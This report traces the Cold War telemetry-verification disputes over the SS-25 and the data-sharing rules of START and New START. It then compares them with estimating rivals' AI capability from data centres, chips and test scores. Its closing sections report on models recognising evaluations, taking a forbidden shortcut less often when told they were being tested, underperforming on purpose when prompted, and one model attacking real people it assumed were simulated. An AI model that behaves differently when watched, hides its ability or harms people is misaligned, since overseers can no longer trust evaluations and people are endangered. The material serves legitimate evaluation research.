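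Under the treaty's rules on stages and propellant, the SS-13 was the only existing missile that could have served as the ancestor. The only other Soviet ICBM with three solid-fuel stages was the SS-16, which SALT II banned outright. The SS-13 had been a disappointment, with faulty guidance and motors, and the Soviet Union had deployed only 60.

To show that the SS-25 was a new type, the United States had to prove that it differed from the SS-13 by more than the treaty's 5 per cent margins. American analysts had never had complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, because the missile was tested before they had their best satellites and had attracted little attention since. The SS-25 had flown only four or five times by March 1984, with most of its telemetry encrypted, and American ships in the Bering Sea were out of action during at least one test. Reagan had acknowledged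 in March 1983 that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation.

The administration nevertheless grew more confident. In January 1984 it called the SS-25 a "probable violation" on evidence that was "somewhat ambiguous". In February 1985 it dropped the qualification. More test flights in the meantime could have improved its figures for the SS-25, but not its old figures for the SS-13.

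In 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. For the SS-25 to be legal, the American estimate of the ratio between the two throw-weights would have had to be too high by a factor of about 1.43. This would have been the case if the SS-13's throw-weight was about 20 per cent greater than the Americans thought and the SS-25's about 16 per cent less. Analysts had made larger errors about the SS-8, but by the 1980s they had far better equipment.

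### The weight of one re-entry vehicle

The administration made a second charge in case the first failed. If the SS-25 really was an existing type, its re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half of its throw-weight, under a rule for single-warhead missiles with a post-boost vehicle. The negotiators wrote this rule to stop either side from building a missile with spare throw-weight and adding warheads later. American intelligence put the SS-25's re-entry vehicle at 40 to 50 per cent of throw-weight, and the administration based its finding on the one test for which it had data.

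Soviet officials replied that the true figure was above 50 per cent, and implied that the test missile had carried a lighter instrument package instead of the real re-entry vehicle. This was possible, since Soviet engineers did alter the payload on early flights, and a single test could not rule it out.

Analysts could have learned a good deal from a single uncoded channel, the acceleration of the post-boost vehicle. If the re-entry vehicle is 40 per cent of the weight, the acceleration after its release is 1.67 times what it was before; if it is 50 per cent, the acceleration doubles. An analyst needs only the ratio of the two readings, so the trace does not have to be calibrated. If their account was true, Soviet engineers could have cleared themselves by sending that channel uncoded on later flights. They also had an innocent reason to encrypt it, because the same record helps in judging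 accuracy.

The Soviet side had another defence that it did not use. A more lenient weight rule applied to missiles without a post-boost vehicle, such as the SS-13. If the SS-25 shared the SS-13's legal category as well as its name, it probably complied.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Reagan administration waited months before taking the encryption complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, reportedly because it did not want to lend legitimacy to a treaty it had refused to ratify. When it raised the complaint in 1983, the Soviet side answered that its encryption did not impede verification, then asked which channels the United States needed.

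American officials declined to say. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they replied that the Soviets already knew. They had some grounds for this, because the Carter administration had reported that the Soviets said at the Vienna summit that information about the parameters the treaty covered must not be encrypted. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff had pointed out in 1979 that the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when missing data impeded verification. According to Gertz, officials also refused because an answer would have shown Moscow the limits of American collection.

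The newsletter was only partly right in arguing that the United States would lose little by naming a channel Soviet engineers had already blocked. A list would still have revealed which readings the analysts could identify, a worry that had helped keep one out of the treaty. It would also have revealed, by omission, which readings they did not need or could get some other way. Still, the refusal to provide a list let Moscow go on encrypting while saying that it had offered to discuss the problem.

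American officials tried to avoid the difficulty by naming a date instead of listing the readings they wanted. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), which several agencies prepared for the commission's autumn session, records their request that the Soviet Union return to its practices of June 1979, when the treaty was signed. The United States had evaluated those practices carefully at the time. But the Soviet side could have asked which flights set the standard, since it had heavily encrypted the telemetry from an SS-18 test in the spring of 1979. The United States had also asked Moscow to stop all encryption, which the treaty did not require.

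The paper says these efforts "continue to make little progress" but recommends repeating the approach from the previous session. The CIA director wanted the delegation to say clearly that encryption must stop if arms control was to survive, but also to keep the issue "low-key".

When asked about concealed data from an SS-25 test, the Soviet commissioner denied the charge and added that the two sides had "no strict obligations" under a treaty neither had ratified. Washington's reading of the law was fairly similar. It held that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, so the Soviet Union had a legal duty until 1981 and only a "political commitment" after that. The administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking both. Most of the heavily encrypted flights took place after the sharpest rise in encryption began, when only the political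 commitment applied.

The Soviet position was also inconsistent. If the treaty imposed no duty, the Soviets had no need to present the SS-25 as an old missile. In the spring of 1985, Soviet delegates even told the commission that they had deployed 18 SS-25 launchers.

### The noncompliance reports and their critics

Congress had required Reagan to report on Soviet compliance. The administration's first report, in January 1984, covered seven issues. An advisory committee produced its own, longer list in October 1984, and the administration issued further reports in February and December 1985.

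The January report called the encryption a plain violation and the SS-25 only a probable one, although the 5 per cent limit was exact and the encryption clause had no agreed test. The United States needed data that only Moscow had to judge the missile's weight, but it could ask its own analysts whether encryption had impeded verification. Their uncertainty about the SS-25 weakened the charge that the missile broke the limit, but it supported the charge that encryption impeded verification.

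Five days after Reagan sent the report to Congress, the Soviet government delivered a list of alleged American violations. It objected to the shelters American crews had placed over Minuteman silos during construction, which it said could have hidden the installation of MIRVed missiles. It also objected to the radar on Shemya. The State Department answered that the shelters had kept out the weather, that crews had stopped using them in 1979, and that the radar was there to verify treaties.

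The political scientist Steven Miller thought the administration was treating unlike disputes alike. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, called the SS-25 a dispute about facts: "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." By contrast, nobody doubted that Soviet encryption practice had changed, but the treaty left each side to decide whether it was being obstructed. Miller also pointed out that the Soviet Union could correct its encryption on the next flight but could not undo the SS-25 tests.

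The two countries had settled a factual dispute quietly before. In the mid-1970s the United States suspected the Soviet Union of building forbidden missile silos, and Moscow supplied information showing that the structures held no missiles. Miller blamed the lack of a similar answer on the American refusal to ratify SALT II, which gave Moscow an excuse not to discuss the treaty. That explains part of the deadlock, but Moscow also had little reason to disclose the SS-13's true weight if it would have proved a violation.

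Gertz (1986) reported that the secret version of the December 1985 report accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a throw-weight limit with the SS-N-23, a submarine-launched missile. The administration left this charge out of the public version because detecting the alleged violation had involved sensitive equipment.

### The end of the SALT limits

On 10 June 1985 Reagan announced that the United States would keep to SALT II for the time being and give the Soviet Union more time to correct its conduct. He called the SS-25 violation irreversible and reserved the right to respond proportionately. The Soviet Union put its first SS-25 regiment on alert the next month. By June 1986 it had deployed 72 of the missiles, according to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger.

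Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 (some accounts give the day before) that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. In his directive, he cited the pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason, along with the continuing Soviet build-up and the lack of progress in negotiations. Encryption was therefore one complaint among several. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

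The commission held a special session in July at Moscow's request. The American side said it would not deploy more missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union as long as the threat did not change significantly. On 28 November 1986 the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, which took the United States over a SALT II ceiling.

The SS-25 was not a militarily significant violation by the test that Brown and Toon had applied in 1979. Each missile carried one warhead, so 72 of them could do little against a thousand Minuteman silos. The Scowcroft Commission had recommended that the United States build its own small single-warhead missile. But the dispute had confirmed the Senate sceptics' fear that the United States could watch a missile through its whole test programme and still be unable to prove its case in the Standing Consultative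 Commission.

### Figures published since

Later figures favour the American charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* lists the SS-25 with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Federation's *RT-2* lists the SS-13 with a nose cone of 500 kilograms and a range of 10,000 to 12,000 kilometres. The SS-13 had no post-boost vehicle, so its nose cone made up most of its throw-weight. The table shows the SS-13 throw-weight that each claim requires, assuming the SS-25's was 1,000 kilograms.

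| Claim | Implied SS-13 throw-weight |
|---|---|
| The SS-25 had twice the throw-weight, as the US government also contended | 500 kg |
| The SS-25 had 50 per cent more | 670 kg |
| The SS-25 was within the 5 per cent limit | At least 950 kg |

The SS-13 could lift 950 kilograms, but only over a shorter distance. It could carry a 1,400-kilogram nose cone 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres, which by simple interpolation means it could carry 950 kilograms about 7,000 to 8,500 kilometres. SALT II's definition of throw-weight lists the parts to be weighed but sets no range, so Soviet officials could have argued that a weight carried over the shorter distance counted. No published account shows that they did.

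The SS-25's history also counts against the Soviet claim. Moscow approved its development on 19 July 1977, during the SALT II talks, and its designers worked from the mobile SS-16 and SS-20. Under the treaty, though, a missile derived from the SS-20 could have been legal if its measurements had matched the SS-13's.

The fear of extra warheads also had some basis. The Soviet Union tested the SS-25 with four warheads at least once but never developed that version further.

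Other measurements remain uncertain. Western sources put the SS-25's CEP at 150 to 300 metres, while Russian sources put it at 900. If the Russian figure is the "maximum error" that Soviet engineers normally used, it corresponds to a CEP of about 390 metres. Sources disagree even on the diameter of the first stage, which an inspector could have measured directly. CSIS gives 1.6 metres and the Federation of American Scientists gives 1.86, a difference of 16 per cent.

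## How later treaties replaced interception with exchange of telemetry

START, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, reversed the SALT II rule that had let each side encrypt telemetry unless that impeded verification. Under START, a government testing an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile had to broadcast every measurement the missile took, unencrypted apart from a few listed exceptions. It then had to send the other side tapes of the flight, with instructions for reading them. By the time the treaty entered into force in December 1994, Russia had taken over the Soviet test programme.

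### What a missile had to broadcast

Under START, engineers could choose what to measure, but they had to broadcast all their measurements. The treaty banned encryption, jamming, and radio beams so narrow that only a few places could receive them. It also banned storing data in a capsule (encapsulation), which the SALT II clause had not mentioned.

The exceptions covered only the front section, the part of the missile that carries the re-entry vehicles. Each side could encapsulate or encrypt front-section data on up to eleven flights a year. The treaty allowed encapsulation because hot, electrically charged gas surrounds a descending re-entry vehicle and blocks its radio, so an onboard recording is the only way to keep those readings.

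Each side could encrypt telemetry from missile types that had left service, and from two flights a year of one current type. Once a side chose a current type, it could not switch to another until it retired that missile. Engineers could encrypt only after the front section had separated, and they could not hide readings about the rocket in the re-entry vehicle's signal.

Each side could therefore keep some data about its warheads' re-entry secret, but it had to reveal how the post-boost vehicle accelerated. That record helps in judging a missile's accuracy, which Soviet negotiators had wanted to keep secret in 1979.

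### After a test flight

The table shows the procedure for one test, based on the protocol as later amended and the American legal commentary on it, both available from FAS.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the flight | The tester announces the launch and gives details that help the other side record it |
| During the flight | The missile broadcasts, and the other side records what it can |
| Within 65 days | The tester hands over tapes, a summary of each tape, data for interpreting them and an acceleration profile |
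| Within 45 days of receiving the tapes | The recipient can complain that they are incomplete or unreadable |
| Within 30 days of a complaint | The tester explains the fault or sends new copies |
| After that | Either side can go to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's forum for disputes |

The interpretive data explained how the signal was organised, including the number of bits in a word, the number of words in a frame, and the position of each reading in the frame. The tester had to name and calibrate only the readings that showed the acceleration of the stages and the post-boost vehicle, their separation times, and the release of re-entry vehicles. The other readings needed only a label, such as a number. An analyst would know which channel carried acceleration, and its scale, but would still have to work out which one carried chamber pressure, as Brandwein had in 1964.

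START avoided the deadlock of the 1980s, when American officials would not say which telemetry channels they needed. The START list came from the treaty's limits, and almost everything else was unencrypted too, so the list did not show which other channels American analysts understood.

The acceleration profile gave at least five readings a second, with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. In Brandwein's example, the acceleration just before the second stage stops firing is about 50.7 metres per second squared. A payload 5 per cent heavier would reduce it to about 48.9, a difference 18 times the required precision. Analysts still had to allow for the weight of the empty stage and any leftover propellant, but they no longer had to read a noisy trace. A country that had made no useful measurements during a test still had to provide a profile based on its engineers'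 estimates.

A dishonest tester could have altered the tapes, so the recipient needed its own interceptions to check them against. The tester did not know exactly what the other side had intercepted, so changing any part of a tape was risky. For a part of the flight that the recipient had not intercepted, analysts could add up the accelerations recorded on the tape and see whether they produced the speed that radar had measured at burnout. According to the American commentary from FAS, a re-entry vehicle that stored its readings also had to broadcast some of them before and after the radio blackout, where possible, so that the other side could test whether the recording was authentic.

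Each side also needed machines that could play the other's tapes. The Americans demonstrated equipment in Washington in August 1992, and the Russians did so in Moscow in January 1993. The United States agreed to supply items including a Panasonic video recorder and an RCA colour monitor. As a gesture of goodwill, it added a telemetry receiver and other equipment that it was not required to provide.

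### Why 1991 and not 1979

START limited the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles to 3,600 tonnes, a little over half of what the Soviet Union had in 1990. The two sides therefore needed to agree on a throw-weight for every type of missile. Moscow declared 4,350 kilograms for the SS-19. If that figure had been 5 per cent too low, a force of 300 SS-19s would have carried about 65 tonnes more than declared, equal to the throw-weight of 15 more missiles.

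But SALT II had also limited weights that analysts could check only from flight data, so the need for data does not by itself explain the move to exchanging telemetry. The Soviet government had also become much more open to inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) notes that treaties since the 1980s have required exchanges of data and on-site inspections to confirm it, although each side still gathers most of its information by national technical means. The Soviet Union accepted American inspectors under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and START provided for twelve kinds of inspection. Once the Soviet government let foreigners count the re-entry vehicles on its missiles, it had less reason to hide recordings of its tests.

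The political change probably mattered most. Two days before the signing, both governments promised as a gesture of goodwill to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry within 120 days, before any treaty required it.

The declared weights also gave new evidence in the dispute over the SS-25. Under START, Moscow declared a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25 and 600 for the SS-13, making the SS-25's figure 67 per cent higher. START had its own rules for calculating throw-weight, but a different method would have had to remove almost all of that gap to bring the SS-25 within SALT II's 5 per cent margin.

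### How the exchange worked

START stayed in force until December 2009. An annex barred each government from publishing the other's telemetry, so outsiders cannot examine the tapes. The early difficulties seem to have been practical, judging by changes to the protocol that extended the deadline for handing over the tapes from 50 days to 65 and added rules on spare parts, repairs and training visits by teams of up to 14 people.

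In 2005 the State Department publicly accused Russia of failing to provide all the required telemetry material for some flight tests. This charge was much simpler than the Reagan administration's charge about encryption, because under START an American official had to show only that a tape had not arrived or would not play, not that anything had impeded verification.

A specific duty to share data has drawbacks that a general ban on hiding it does not. Negotiators had to foresee how a tester might evade the duty, and the result was a long protocol with four annexes. Exchange also depended on the tester's cooperation after every flight. A government could withhold the tapes, and the other side would know at once but could do little beyond complaining or leaving the treaty. The SALT II clause required much less of the two governments, which is partly why they could agree on it in 1979.

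### New START

The United States and Russia began negotiating a replacement for START I in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that telemetry was delaying the agreement because Russia argued that it should no longer have to share the data. Russia was developing new missiles at the time and the United States was not, so sharing telemetry would have revealed more about Russia's missiles than about American ones.

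According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the two countries signed New START on 8 April 2010 and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not limit throw-weight. START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so it needed flight data to check that neither side tested the type with more. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile and check the number. No limit in the treaty depended on telemetry, so the two militaries kept exchanging it mainly to show some openness.

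The rules reflected this smaller role. Each side would share data on the same number of launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to include. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, banned encryption on launches that a side might offer for exchange but allowed any method of hiding the data on the others. It excluded readings from re-entry vehicles and required a description of the signal's format, but no acceleration profile.

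The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for discussion, worked out the details. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its recordings and playback equipment. A second agreement, signed the same day, ended the shared data at the command that separated the post-boost vehicle from the last main stage, so the recipient could not use the data to count the releases of re-entry vehicles. That command was the only reading the tester had to identify by name, so an analyst who wanted the acceleration had to find and calibrate the channel without help.

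Every year the commission also issued a *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, which set how many launches each side would share telemetry from. All eight decisions from 2012 to 2019 set the number at one per side, out of a maximum of five. The tapes also came late, because the commission chose the number in the year after the launches and the two sides then had 60 days to hand over the recordings. Russia or the United States could have launched a missile in January 2017 and waited until June 2018 to provide the data.

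| | SALT II | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights covered by a duty to share | None | Every ICBM and submarine-launched missile test | One a year for each side in practice |
| Encryption | Allowed unless it impeded verification | Banned, except for some front-section data | Allowed on any launch not offered for exchange |
| Data handed over | None | Tapes, a key to the main readings and an acceleration profile | Recordings up to separation of the post-boost vehicle, with a description of the format |
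| Longest wait for data | | 65 days | About 17 months |

A commentary in The Daily Signal objected that Russia would probably share data from its ageing missiles and encrypt tests of its new ones, and that American understanding of the new missiles would decline dramatically. The rules allowed Russia to do this. The loss mattered less for verifying the treaty, which did not limit how much a missile could lift, than for learning what Russia's new weapons could do. But without a treaty Russia could have encrypted every test, so New START still gave the United States some telemetry, even if the one flight shared each year was of an old missile.

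### Suspension and expiry

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START for five years. The pandemic had already stopped inspections, which did not resume. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said that Russia would stay within the numerical limits. In June 2023 the United States responded by withholding telemetry from its launches, among other measures.

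The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

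The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). They reached no detailed arms control agreement (EconoTimes, *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal*, 2026).

No treaty now requires either country to share telemetry or leave any of it unencrypted, so each again has to rely on what it can intercept. A 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START, requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any ICBM or submarine-launched missile, much as Senator Glenn had wanted in 1979. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe this agreement, but the agreement does not limit the encryption of telemetry.

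## Estimating a rival's AI capability from partial signals

No treaty obliges a government or a company to hand over test data on its AI models. Anyone estimating the capability of a rival's models has to work from outside evidence, much as American analysts did with Soviet missiles. The AI researchers quoted below do not make this comparison, so the parallels with missiles are this report's inferences.

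An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by running an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. This calculation, the training run, is AI's closest equivalent to a missile test flight, but it broadcasts no data. Developers log the readings an analyst would most want, such as how quickly the model's errors fell, on their own computers. Outsiders can detect the waste heat and photograph the large buildings that house the chips.

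AI analysts also have no equivalent of the laws of motion, which relate a missile's acceleration to its weight in the same way whichever country built it. Researchers have fitted curves relating the amount of computing in a training run to the skill of the finished model, but the curves shift with the data and the training methods. However, rivals often sell access to their models, so analysts can test them directly, which American analysts could not do with the SS-18 in 1975.

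### What each signal bounds

In Brandwein's method acceleration set a ceiling on payload. The signals from AI developers also set floors and ceilings.

| Signal | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a public service | Floor under the skill of the model on sale | Unreleased models, and tasks the provider blocks |
| Published scores | Floor, under conditions the developer chose | Tests the developer left out, and everyday work |
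| Released weights | Exact size of the model and the memory it needs | Training data, and any stronger model kept back |
| Data centres | Ceiling on the computing one site can do in a given time | Who uses the site, and for what |
| Chip supply | Ceiling on the computing capacity a country can install | Capacity rented abroad |
| Prices | Rough ceiling on what an answer costs to produce | Whether the provider sells at a loss |
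| Staff statements and job advertisements | Which chips and methods a developer is at least trying | Boasting and bluff |
| Secret intelligence | Possibly anything, including internal test results | Outsiders cannot check it |

A test score can overstate a model's skill, and so fail as a lower bound, if the model saw the test's answers during training or found a way to cheat.

Released weights are the best of these signals. Publishing them is roughly like the Soviet Union's display of the SS-6 in Paris, except that outsiders can also run the model and take their own measurements. They still have to guess how much computing the developer used to train it.

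Staff statements need checking against something physical, as Khrushchev's boast about building missiles like sausages did. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared leaked remarks by the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with technical papers and supply-chain data. It also asked whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Part of the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) discusses what job advertisements reveal about Chinese developers.

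Chip supply gives the firmest upper limit on a country's AI capability. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips made in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

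On secret intelligence, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government keeps a credible estimate of its own. Its companion article tried to add up Chinese demand for computing instead of supply. The least certain part, which includes surveillance, military-related work and recommendation systems, made up about 32 per cent of its estimated total.

### The Horinger estimate

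In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the reasoning, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the evidence building by building.

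Cottier and Bye started with cooling, which limits how much power the chips can draw because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. They used commercial satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at each building. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers. They left it out because modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and so need far more cooling. The remaining four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

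They then had to decide which buildings were working. At three of them, some of the cooling fans showed coloured ghost images. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. One of the three also had what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower, and another had cars outside. The fourth building showed no sign of operation, and Epoch AI expected it to open in December.

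Epoch AI also assumed that the server racks were only about 76 per cent full, the reported rate for the surrounding district. This seems to be why its total for all four buildings is 216 megawatts instead of 286. The three working buildings account for 170 megawatts.

Photographs of a data center's roof don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. By their sales estimates, that meant 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They used the Nvidia H100 as the unit for comparing these with American chips. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site came to 81,000 "H100-equivalents", about one-fourteenth of Colossus 2's total.

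The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The next table shows this range as shares of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site, assuming that capacity is known exactly. It also includes a case with full racks.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 36,000 | 3% |
| Central estimate | 81,000 | 7% |
| Same buildings, every rack full | 107,000 | 9% |
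| High end of the interval | 141,000 | 12% |

The top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom, but even at the top, Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. We can therefore be much more confident in the ranking than in the estimate of Horinger's size.

The procedure resembles the Backfire estimates more than the missile ones. The Air Force also started from photographs, and it overestimated the bomber's range, perhaps largely because it credited the aircraft with too much fuel. Using a 76 per cent occupancy rate guards against a similar mistake, though the rate is a district average and was not measured at the site. Cottier and Bye also checked their answer against total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold roughly a ninth of them. That share is plausible, but this check can only rule out an impossible figure.

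### What the site says about the models

The estimate does put a ceiling on a training run, but only for a given length of time. Epoch AI gives the site a peak rate of $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second, counted in 8-bit arithmetic. Over 90 days that is about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, and a real run would achieve only part of it. Colossus 2 could do the same work in under a week. A developer using the smaller site could do more by letting the run continue for a year.

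Outsiders also don't know who uses the chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves varied customers, and its servers suit both training new models and answering users' questions with existing ones. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's answers at that point came from Western hardware. Such reports go out of date quickly. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* described Chinese chips as already running popular models for users and beginning to power training runs.

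Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity abroad, which photographs of Inner Mongolia would not show. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could narrow the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is more than eight times Horinger's capacity and about equal to that of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March.

The 7 per cent figure compares one site with one other. Treating it as the ratio between Chinese and American AI requires several further assumptions, most of them wrong. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

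FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that imagery gives an independent check on what companies publish and could help monitor future AI agreements. The Horinger example supports this for buildings and power, but the images are little help in judging models.

### Reading a rival by one's own systems

Reading Soviet traces by American rockets misled analysts about the SS-6, and an AI analyst who calibrates on one company's models runs the same risk. Suppose that a developer's skill at training can be written as a single factor $\eta$, the amount of learning it gets from each operation. (This is a simplification, but enough to show the problem.) The result of a training run then depends on

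$$E = C\,\eta$$

where $C$ is the number of operations. An analyst at an American company knows that company's own $\eta$ and assumes the rival's is the same. If the rival's is really three times higher, an analyst who works back from the model's score will think the rival used three times as much computing as it did. An analyst who correctly counts the rival's chips will make the opposite mistake and expect a model only a third as good, measured by $E$. Someone who has both kinds of evidence can notice that they disagree and estimate $\eta$ from the gap.

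The rival's $\eta$ probably differs. Chinese developers have been short of chips, and Hugging Face links the shortage to training techniques that use less computing and suit particular hardware. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A distilled model can score well after relatively little computing because another company has already done much of the computing. Lambert's podcast also discussed how far distillation explains the closeness of Chinese models to American ones.

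The H100-equivalent is a unit based on an American chip. ChinaTalk explains that it divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed is only part of what determines how much computing a data centre delivers. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that Western observers misjudge Huawei by comparing single chips, since it makes up for weaker ones by linking many of them through fast optical networks and large pools of memory. However, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which would keep users further from peak speed. The figure of 81,000 doesn't account for Huawei's linking of chips or for the software problems.

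### Scores without aim points

Analysts who watched warheads fall on Kamchatka did not know where the Soviet testers had aimed. An AI model's test scores are similarly incomplete, because a wrong answer may mean that the model could not do the task, or that it refused, misread the instructions, lacked a tool it needed or held back. Repeating the test a thousand times measures the random scatter but does not reveal a shortfall common to every run.

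AI adds a difficulty that missiles did not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before release, discusses this problem. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

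A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tried to measure how such suspicion affects behaviour, using a task designed to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 per cent to 53 for Fable 5.1. The results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

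Anthropic's own audits covered more behaviour but provide less information about the effect of test recognition. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal state linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of which way those choices went or how much they changed the results. An analyst therefore knows that the results are biased but cannot correct for the bias.

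A model that hides its ability is the worrying case for someone estimating a rival's strength, but there is less evidence of this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but found no cases so far of them doing so unprompted, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Prompted underperformance could still mislead a rival. A developer could secretly instruct its public model to do badly on questions that look like a foreign government's tests, and that model would then do worse on those questions than the one in the laboratory.

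A model's belief that it is under test can also be false. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is artificial.

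Soviet files at least contained the testers' own accuracy figures, but an AI developer's files may contain no comparable measure of what its models can do, so a spy who copied them could be left as uncertain as the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. METR, an evaluation group, gained unusually close access to Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain how to read much of the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

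### How long an estimate stays good

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

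Soviet missiles improved far more slowly. According to figures in Kataev's papers, the CEP of the best multiple-warhead missiles halved about every eight or nine years between the mid-1970s and 1988. A time horizon and a CEP measure different things, so the ratio between their rates of improvement has no meaning, but an estimator can compare how long each figure remains useful. The agencies took almost eight years to correct their estimate for the SS-19, which was still deployed by then, whereas an AI model would no longer be in use after eight years.

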